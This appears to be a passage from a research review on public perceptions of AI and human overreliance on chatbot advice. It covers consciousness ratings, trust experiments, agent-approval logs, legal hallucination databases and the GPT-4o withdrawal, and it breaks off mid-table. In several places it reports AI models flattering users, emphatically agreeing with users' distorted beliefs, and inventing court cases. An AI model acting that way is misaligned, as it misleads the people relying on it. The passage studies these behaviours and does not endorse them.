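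| Source | What people judged | Had they just talked to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Whether GPT-4o was conscious, on a five-point scale | Yes | 75% chose the top two points |
| Dreksler and colleagues | The probability that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 | No | Median of 5% among the US public |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Whether the LLM they use most seems to express sadness | Not necessarily | 11% said yes |
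| Waytz and colleagues | Whether unpredictable gadgets had minds, free will, emotions and so on | No | Average of 2.02 out of 7 |

The most obvious difference is in the questions. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience for their participants. Someone who sees only the word "conscious" might take it to mean "alert" or "paying attention", which describes a responsive chatbot quite well. The word may also have different associations in different languages. Waytz and colleagues told participants to take the questions about gadgets "literally not figuratively", which probably discouraged high ratings for gadgets that merely behaved oddly.

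The scale affects the result too. On a five-point scale, someone who leans slightly towards "conscious" will choose 4 and be counted in the 75 per cent. The same person could put the probability that the chatbot is conscious at 5 per cent or 60 per cent. The Digital Future Center's figure for thinking and reasoning also depended heavily on which answers counted as a yes.

The answers also depend on who is asked. In the GPT-4o study, the two groups of countries differed by 0.69 points, which was larger than the effect of making the chatbot as human-like as the researchers could. Individuals also differ in how prone they are to anthropomorphise. *Who Sees Human?* describes a questionnaire that measures these differences, which are stable. A small sample could therefore include unusually many people who readily anthropomorphise.

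A recent conversation with an AI probably raises the ratings. The people in the GPT-4o study had just received several minutes of fluent, friendly replies, while someone answering a general question about AI might be thinking of a search summary or a robot in a film. What people have recently read or watched about AI may also affect their ratings. But no study in the table asked the same people the same question before and after a conversation, so the studies can't separate the effect of conversation from the effects of wording, scale and sample.

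### Belief, manner of speaking or reaction

Two people can give a chatbot the same rating for consciousness and mean different things by it. One may believe that the chatbot has experiences, while the other may use "conscious" as the closest word for something that kept track of the conversation. Kempton's farmer similarly called his furnace "she" without thinking it was a woman.

A rating can also express a reaction that persists even when the person knows it is mistaken, just as the moon looks larger near the horizon even to an astronomer. Freire and colleagues suggest that language can have a similar effect, which they call "linguistic pareidolia" after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The ELIZA effect is an older name for something similar, after an early chatbot whose users credited it with more understanding than its simple program justified.

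Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people who were rating how much gadgets had minds of their own, to test whether such ratings were only figures of speech. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity than predictable ones in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, and this activity corresponded to the participants' ratings. The researchers concluded that the ratings may not be just metaphor.

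The region also processes rewards and prediction errors, so its activity can't prove that people were thinking about minds. Even if they were, they may not have believed that the gadgets had minds, just as someone reading a novel thinks about what the characters want without believing that they exist. Four of the 23 participants gave every gadget the lowest possible rating.

In the second GPT-4o study, the design changes that raised ratings for "humanlike" did not raise ratings for "conscious". Participants therefore seem to have distinguished between the two words, unless the ratings for consciousness were already too high to rise much further.

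A better test might be whether people act on their ratings. Someone who believes that a chatbot can suffer should be somewhat reluctant to insult it. *Who Sees Human?* reports that people who anthropomorphise more also show more moral concern for nonhuman things, and give them more responsibility and trust. Researchers have also compared people's ratings of an LLM's mental states with how much they follow its advice. But behaviour can be misleading too. Nass's participants were polite to computers while denying that they would be, so someone who thanks a chatbot may not believe that it has a mind.

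## Experiments on trust and overreliance

Following a chatbot's advice about a loan or a medicine can have serious consequences. Psychologists distinguish between trust, an attitude towards a system, and reliance, acting on its output. People can say they trust a chatbot and then ignore its advice, or follow its advice despite distrusting it because they have nothing better. Critics of human-like AI usually worry that its human-like qualities make people trust it more than its performance warrants (overtrust), so that they follow its advice when it is wrong (overreliance).

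### Two ways to go wrong

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. How often someone follows advice overall is a poor measure of either.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 of them right. Ana accepts every answer, Ben checks the answers and rejects those that look doubtful, and Cal tosses a coin:

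| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 90 |
| Ben | 81 | 4 | 40% | 10% | 87 |
| Cal | 45 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50 |

Ana has the best score even though her overreliance rate is the worst possible. Ben caught six wrong answers by checking, but he also rejected nine right ones. His checking would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true of drug doses.

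Ana doesn't necessarily overtrust the system either. If she would get 60 questions right on her own and can't tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, she should accept all of its answers as long as she expects it to get more than 60 right. She might expect it to get 70 right, which would be an underestimate. If the system had got only 50 right, accepting every answer would have been a mistake. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a review of the subject, traces reliance to judgements about how likely the system is to be right, how likely the user is to be right, and what is at stake.

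Researchers who study pilots and other operators call it "complacency" when someone monitors an automated system less than they should. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that complacency is most common when the system is very reliable and the operator has other work to do. In one experiment the paper describes, the system's reliability did not affect complacency when operators had only a single task. An operator who shifts attention from a machine that rarely fails to a job that nobody else is doing may be acting rationally, though this delays the discovery of the rare failure.

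### Expecting machines to be perfect

In the early 2000s Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people approach machines with a "perfect automation schema". On this theory, people know that humans make mistakes but expect a machine to work flawlessly. They therefore trust a machine more than a person at first, but after a single error they trust it less than the person.

Later research separated two beliefs within this idea. One is a high expectation of machines, measured with questionnaire statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The other is the all-or-none belief that a machine is broken if it makes an error, which is reasonable for a pocket calculator but not for an LLM. Merritt and colleagues report that the two beliefs are only weakly related, and that only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

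Two well-known findings from the following years seem to conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors tended to avoid it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from other people, which they called "algorithm appreciation". The perfect automation schema could explain both findings, because Dietvorst's effect depended on seeing the algorithm err, and Logg's participants generally hadn't seen any errors.

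### A colleague, an AI and a fixed program

In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) tested the schema on AI in three online experiments. Participants assessed loan applications in the first, estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was suspiciously bright in the second, and estimated the share of reactive particles in chemical containers in the third. Each participant made ten decisions with the help of a recommendation.

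Some participants thought the recommendations came from an AI based on deep neural networks and learned parameters. Others thought they came from a "decision support system" with a fixed algorithm, or from an experienced colleague. Everyone read that their adviser was more than 90 per cent reliable. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for somebody with no job and a lot of debt. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

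| Task | Human colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical containers | 79 | 67 | 67 |

Participants trusted the human more than the machines in all three experiments, whereas the perfect automation schema predicts that the machines would start with more trust and lose more of it after the error. Rieger and colleagues also found no sign that participants forgave the human more readily. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small difference in forgiveness, but the gap in overall trust is fairly large and consistent.

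Participants also underestimated their advisers' reliability. They put it at 85 per cent for loans, 77 for X-rays and 75 for containers, when the true figure was 90 or 100 per cent. In the loan experiment, the kind of adviser affected neither this estimate nor how closely people followed the recommendations, so the extra trust in the human colleague didn't lead to extra reliance.

Of the 450 participants who received the obviously wrong recommendation, 77 (17 per cent) followed it exactly. The researchers couldn't tell whether these participants trusted the advice too much or weren't paying attention, so they excluded them from these averages. The results about forgiveness therefore apply only to people who didn't simply accept the error.

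The description of the human probably mattered too. Rieger and colleagues note that the human in their experiments was an expert, unlike the human partners in earlier studies. In a later study, they found that people trusted an AI less than a human expert but more than a novice, and forgave its errors no less readily. They call this pattern an "imperfect automation schema". In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues define it as a pattern in which trust in both humans and AI falls after a failure and slowly recovers as correct recommendations follow, but trust in the AI stays below trust in the expert throughout.

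To judge whether people treat AI differently from older automation, it is more useful to compare the two machines in Rieger and colleagues' experiment with each other than with the human. One group read that their adviser had learned its parameters, and another read that somebody had set them in advance. This made no reliable difference to trust or to how much responsibility people gave the adviser. The researchers suggest that both kinds of system may look like a black box to most people.

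However, the AI in these experiments was only a label and a short description, and its advice was a coloured recommendation on a screen. The researchers collected their data between November 2020 and April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People who have since spent years talking to chatbots may consider the difference more important.

People's preferences also depended on whether they were the ones being judged. When Rieger and colleagues asked who should assess participants' own loan applications, participants preferred either machine to the human, although their average willingness to be assessed was below the midpoint of the scale even for the machines. The researchers suggest that people want fairness and consistency from someone who judges them, and expertise from someone who helps them.

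*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had. Whether the "AI" label increases or reduces reliance seems to depend on the task and on what people compare the AI with.

### Confident wording and longer answers

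A loan recommendation shown in green or red gives a person little information for judging it besides its source. A chatbot's answer also comes with an explanation, which can sound more or less certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied whether people can use these explanations to judge when an LLM is right.

Steyvers and colleagues measured the LLM's confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. To compare the model's confidence with people's, they calculated how often the right answer received the higher confidence across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

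The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the explanations scored only about 0.6, so very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached them. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. The models got only about half right, so people who expected their usual performance would have overestimated them.

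In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation (a median of 115 words for one of the models), a short one or none. People believed the answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

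Confident wording isn't harmful in itself. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were noticeably better at judging whether the model was right, although their own answers to the questions did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, people agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent. They therefore had no better option than to accept the model's answer, even if they knew it was doubtful.

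Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combined people's reactions to confident wording with how often such wording is mistaken:

overreliance risk = P(person relies | strong wording) × P(answer is wrong | strong wording)

They measured the first part with bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese. Each person saw a difficult geography question and the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. The second part came from the models' answers to a standard test. These are the results for two models in two languages:

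| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded replies people relied on | 66% | 79% |
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk with GPT-4o | 7% | 12% |
| Strongly worded Llama 3.1 8B answers that were wrong | 38% | 70% |
| Overreliance risk with Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 55% |

The reliance rate is the same for both models because participants didn't know which model had written the replies. The much higher risk with Llama comes entirely from its mistakes (its developers didn't officially support Japanese). With GPT-4o in English, a person who relied on every strongly worded answer would have been wrong only 11 per cent of the time, so whether relying on two-thirds of them is too much depends on how much effort it takes to look the answer up.

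The Japanese results show why adding cautious phrases may not be enough. In Japanese, most of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, as is usual among Japanese speakers, yet the bilingual participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. They may have taken "I think" as ordinary politeness. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements with no marker of confidence even more than on emphatic ones. LLMs rarely include such markers unless instructed to, so a chatbot can mislead people just by stating an answer.

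Displaying uncertainty in other ways can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing users how uncertain the model was about individual tokens made them agree with it more, without helping them find its errors. Showing uncertainty about relations within the answer made them follow fewer links and do fewer web searches. Perhaps users take a detailed display of uncertainty as a sign that the answer has already been checked.

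*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped using it, and feedback on their performance only partly corrected this.

### Wrong answers that people could have checked

People may have no way of knowing that an answer about an obscure capital city is wrong. It is more worrying if they accept a wrong answer they could have corrected themselves. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but a little arithmetic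 shows that it costs 5.

In three experiments, 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant whose answers the researchers had made either accurate or faulty. According to Freire and colleagues' summary, accurate advice improved people's scores, and faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people without an assistant. Consulting the AI raised people's confidence even when it led them to the wrong answer. Participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73 per cent of the time and overruled it 20 per cent of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in the blog post *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

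Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people accept an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own judgement. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for long division. The fall in scores is good evidence of overreliance, because some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. But the same willingness to accept answers helped people when the advice was accurate, so the result doesn't show that consulting an AI is generally a bad idea.

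*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. When nothing was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions, got fewer right, and felt more confident than people without it. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this, so at least some could judge the advice better when they had a reason to. Incentives also improved performance in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy.

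Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence, or had less "need for cognition" (roughly, how much a person enjoys thinking hard). In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), low need for cognition was also the trait most clearly related to being persuaded by an AI adviser. Neither result requires people to see the AI as human-like, because someone who dislikes thinking hard has a reason to accept an answer from any source.

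### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people who see more of a mind in an LLM also follow its advice more. In July and August 2024, 410 Americans answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier.

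Participants were right 62.7 per cent of the time before seeing the advice, which was right 62.5 per cent of the time. They disagreed with the advice on 39 per cent of questions and switched answers in 58 per cent of those cases. This barely changed their accuracy, which ended at 63.1 per cent.

Each question had only two possible answers, so when a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Because participants and the advice were about equally accurate overall, each was right in about half of these conflicts, and switching to the advice could help only if people knew when to do it. Judging from the averages, they switched in roughly 60 per cent of the conflicts in which the advice was right and 57 per cent of those in which it was wrong, so they could hardly tell the difference.

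Participants may have been reasonable to switch to ChatGPT's answers. Someone who is right 63 per cent of the time and expects ChatGPT to be right 80 per cent of the time should expect it to be right in about 70 per cent of their disagreements, if the two make mistakes independently. That would justify switching more often than these participants did. They also had little chance to discover how poor the advice was, because the only feedback was on whether they remembered what ChatGPT had chosen. They switched about as often in the second half of the task as in the first.

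Participants also rated how far ChatGPT was capable of 20 mental states, on scales from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for states related to intelligence, such as memory, and 12 for states related to experience, such as guilt. For consciousness, 43 per cent chose the lowest possible rating and the average was 22. Colombatto and colleagues then compared these ratings with what people did and what they said about trust:

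| What people attributed to ChatGPT | Following its advice | Saying they trust its advice in general |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Followed it more | Not reported |
| Experience | Followed it slightly less | Not reported |
| Consciousness | No increase (correlation of −0.10) | Trusted it more (correlation of 0.25) |

The data were about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings had no relationship with advice-taking than if they had a positive one. People who said they trusted ChatGPT on the task did follow its advice more (a correlation of 0.58). But consciousness ratings were related only to how much people said they trusted ChatGPT in general, not to whether they changed their answers. A survey that measured only stated trust would have wrongly suggested that people who think ChatGPT is conscious are more likely to follow its advice.

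People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as more volatile or biased, and therefore as a worse source of facts.

These results don't prove that believing an LLM is intelligent causes people to follow its advice. The researchers didn't change anyone's beliefs about ChatGPT, and people who like technology might both rate it as intelligent and accept its advice. The ratings were similar whether people gave them before or after the quiz, so following the advice probably didn't raise them much. Believing that ChatGPT has a good memory presumably also affects whether people ask it for facts.

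### Whether a human-like chatbot causes overtrust

To test whether human-likeness has a causal effect, Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gave different people more or less human-like versions of a chatbot that recommended an investment. The study had 1,256 participants. The chatbot had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or something like "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly or a procedural style.

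None of these features had a significant effect on trust. But people who saw the chatbot as more human-like, regardless of version, reported more trust in its competence (a correlation of 0.39) and more emotional trust in it (0.59). Reani and colleagues conclude that design affects trust through how human-like the chatbot seems. The correlations could also arise because people who like a chatbot rate it higher on everything.

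The experiment can't settle this, because the design barely changed how human-like the chatbot seemed. The most human-like version scored only 0.57 points above the most machine-like one on a seven-point scale. If the correlations were entirely causal, that difference should have raised the two kinds of trust by only about 0.1 and 0.2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. The participants also didn't have to invest anything, so the study measured stated trust rather than reliance.

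Other experiments also had mixed results. *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025) describes research by Lalot and Bertram in which people read conversations with a fictional chatbot. When the chatbot used the user's name and mentioned earlier conversations, participants thought it was more human, competent and benevolent, and were more willing to share personal information with it. However, their overall trust in it was not significantly higher. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found no overall effect on trust. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth increased trust, but less than competence did.

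In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 38 to 44 per cent of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to a chatbot, whether or not it was warm or tailored its replies to them. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance.

A friendly manner or a human name therefore doesn't seem to cause overreliance on factual advice in general. It can make people like a chatbot more and sometimes say they trust it more. But people follow advice mainly when they think the source is competent, so human-like features are most likely to cause overreliance when they make a system seem more capable than it is. This may be why more of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants handed every maths problem to the AI when it was called Morgan.

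Confident wording such as "I am sure" makes people believe wrong answers, but it is harder to classify as an anthropomorphic feature, because a label reading "high confidence" might have the same effect without suggesting a mind. The main experiments by Steyvers and colleagues didn't include an impersonal version, so they can't show whether the overtrust comes from the humanlike phrasing or from the stated confidence.

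The answer may also differ for personal advice. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion could matter more for questions about relationships or mental health than for a question about the population of Colombia. A person may reasonably want personal advice from someone who knows what heartbreak is like, so seeming to have emotions could increase a chatbot's influence there, even though it reduced the chatbot's influence in the geography quiz.

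## Records of how people use AI outside the laboratory

In most experiments on trust, people spend a few minutes on somebody else's task, and the researchers choose which errors the advice contains. In ordinary use, people work on their own problems, have something to lose, and can learn about a system over months. AI companies keep records of this use, and court decisions and social media posts also document it. These records show what people did, but rarely what they believed about the system or whether its answer was right, so researchers can't use them to measure how often people rely on AI too much. Companies that study their own products also have a stake in the results, and outsiders usually can't check those results because the conversations are private.

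### Letting an agent work without approval

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic studied its use in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked permission before each action by default. Users could instead approve everything automatically, and could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts how often users with accounts opened after 19 September 2025 did each. A "turn" is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts to when it stops.

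| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users have learned which moments need attention. If they were simply coming to trust the agent too much, they should approve more actions automatically and interrupt less.

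The explanation is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions could occur without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose a programmer objects to three commands in every hundred. While she approves commands by hand, she can object by refusing permission. Once approval is automatic, she has to interrupt instead, so her interruptions increase even though she objects as often as before.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17 per cent. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the reasons. The logs can't rule out overtrust because they don't include a count of the harmful actions users let through.

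The experienced users are also an unusual group. Reaching 750 sessions within five months of signing up takes about five sessions a day, and people who do so may have been readier to delegate from the beginning. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and Anthropic expects the shift towards delegation to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

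People who approve each of an AI's actions by hand don't necessarily check them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, which could be good judgement, since most requests are probably harmless. To test this, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

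The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to show that human approval works badly, because it published the result while replacing approval requests with an automated check. Still, the pattern fits older research on complacency among people who monitor reliable machines.

Users are much more critical of an agent's plan for a whole piece of work than of its individual commands, and they reject 39 per cent of plans. They may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, but the rejections show that the same people who readily approve individual commands will object to a larger decision.

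### Handing over personal judgements

Programmers mostly delegate technical work to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked instead for conversations in which people might hand over their view of reality, their moral judgements, or decisions that depend on their values. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, had LLMs screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

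The ratings measure the potential for harm, not harm itself. For example, a patient who relies on a doctor's account of an illness could be misled, even if the doctor never does so. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a person's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, and under 1 per cent of those about software development. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since decisions about code seldom involve personal values, so the gap doesn't show that programmers check answers more carefully.

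In one cluster of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and seemed to send the model's messages almost word for word. Some people later regretted sending messages the model had drafted and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in this way in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

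Here the mistaken belief often came from the user, whereas in most experiments on overreliance the wrong answer came from the machine. When the model distorted someone's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing emphatically with what they already thought, for example that strangers were following them. Users usually sought this agreement and built on it. Telling them to check the AI's claims against their own judgement wouldn't help much.

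Strong attachment to the AI and treating it as an authority were most closely associated with signs of actual harm. In the geography quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT took slightly less of its advice. This contrast only weakly supports their suggestion that personal advice may work differently, because distress may make a person both more attached and easier to influence.

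Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Shaw and Nave similarly found that consulting an AI made people more confident even when it led them to a wrong answer, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was good.

The LLM ratings are fairly rough. Over 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

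People may also question a reply less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were more likely to specify what they wanted, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower and the share who questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people believe an answer more. However, people may test an app by opening it or show a draft to a colleague, and neither would appear in the conversation.

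### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports an analysis of over 3 million conversations and a randomised trial. For the conversation analysis, the researchers used an LLM to detect cues such as expressions of affection or requests for emotional support. They concentrated on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most rarely or never produced a given cue, while for a small number it appeared in more than half of their conversations. This small group would barely affect an average over all users.

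A survey of 4,076 users, also by Phang and colleagues, found that only a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend. Those who did also showed more emotional cues in their conversations, which is some evidence that they meant it. But respondents chose whether to take the survey, and the comparison included only about 400 of them.

For the trial, the researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, practical or with no set subject). Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

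By the end of a trial in which everyone used ChatGPT, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Participants who used it longest were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence. The researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Among people who used ChatGPT for equal lengths of time, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. That comparison isn't fully random either, because the voice could affect how long somebody talks.

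The trial is better evidence than ordinary use of whether a voice makes conversations more emotional, because the researchers decided who got a voice. In an earlier sample of ordinary use, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, ChatGPT's replies contained emotional cues more often in text than in either voice condition. ChatGPT used more of these cues with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but users didn't necessarily respond with more of their own. Much of the difference in ordinary use may therefore come from who chooses to talk aloud and what they talk about.

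### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have strong reasons to check their work, and a search is usually enough to find out whether a court case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would teach other professionals to be careful, but two years later he called that assumption naive.

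Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. The database had reached 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of the people responsible were lawyers, but most were representing themselves. A few were deciding the case, including an arbitrator whose award a Québec court annulled for relying on authorities that didn't exist.

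The total can't show how often people fail to check, because it depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = drafts written with AI × share with invented material × share where the filer misses it × share that a court writes about and the database finds

Only the third factor measures failures of checking. The first is unknown, and the second varies by tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent even in specialised legal tools that retrieve real documents. A person using such a tool has more reason to expect real cases than someone using a general chatbot, and Charlotin lists incidents involving both kinds of tool.

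For the same reason, the database can't show whether lawyers check better than other people do. Of the 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64 per cent involved people without a lawyer and 18 per cent involved lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these shares don't establish how often each group makes such errors.

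The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models. If Charlotin is right, people may be checking AI output no more than before but have fewer fabrications to catch.

Some of the decline may also disappear as more cases are added to the database. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of only 712 at the end of December 2025. More than 200 older cases therefore seem to have been discovered later, and the counts for recent quarters could grow in the same way.

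In the experiments, paying people for accuracy made them judge AI advice better but didn't eliminate their mistakes. The court cases likewise show that lawyers don't always check AI output, even when the stakes are high. One incident cost an Alabama lawyer $17,200 and led to a referral to the state bar. The court cases can't show how much high stakes encourage checking, because a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no record. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

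### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had used in their conversations across ten countries. Many users protested, and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. Early in 2026 it announced that developers would lose access as well. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users described GPT-4o as a companion and called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

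*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects comments in Japanese and English from after a new model replaced GPT-4o. One Japanese user wrote of having "cried all morning" over the loss of a friend, and an English speaker compared the change to losing a companion. Others complained only that the new model reasoned worse or performed unevenly.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest, of which only 402 (27 per cent) expressed a relationship with the model or an attachment to it. The share among all ChatGPT users is unknown, because those who didn't mind the change had little reason to write about it. In OpenAI's less one-sided survey from November 2024, both ordinary and heavy users of voice mode said they were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users were slightly more distressed by them.

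People who called the new model "cold" were treating a software update as a change of character. This may be reasonable, because a new model has different weights, which can change its manner in thousands of situations at once, and "colder" may be the shortest way to predict how its replies will differ. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, as its title indicates, disputes that the newer models are less empathetic. If the paper is right, users may have been reacting to some other difference in style, or to losing a model they were used to.

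Many protesters had practical reasons to prefer GPT-4o. They had spent time learning its quirks, working out how to phrase requests, and building routines around the answers it tended to give. They had become good at predicting it, even if they couldn't have explained how it worked. With GPT-5 they had to learn much of this again, at a time they hadn't chosen.

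## How people explain AI behaviour and whether explanations help them predict it

Users who called GPT-4o's successor "cold" were explaining its replies by its character. They could instead have pointed to how OpenAI trained the model or what happened inside it as it wrote. A good test of any of these explanations, however satisfying, is whether it helps someone predict what the system will do next.

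### Three explanations of one reply

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan and it replies that the plan is excellent. A friend might give a *reason*, saying that the chatbot wanted to be encouraging. A developer might point to the *training history*, saying that training made flattery more likely because human raters preferred flattering replies. A researcher who can examine the model's internal activity might describe a *mechanism*, saying that certain patterns of activity, called features, were strong while the model wrote the praise.

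All three explanations could be true at once, but they support different predictions:

| Explanation | What it helps to predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
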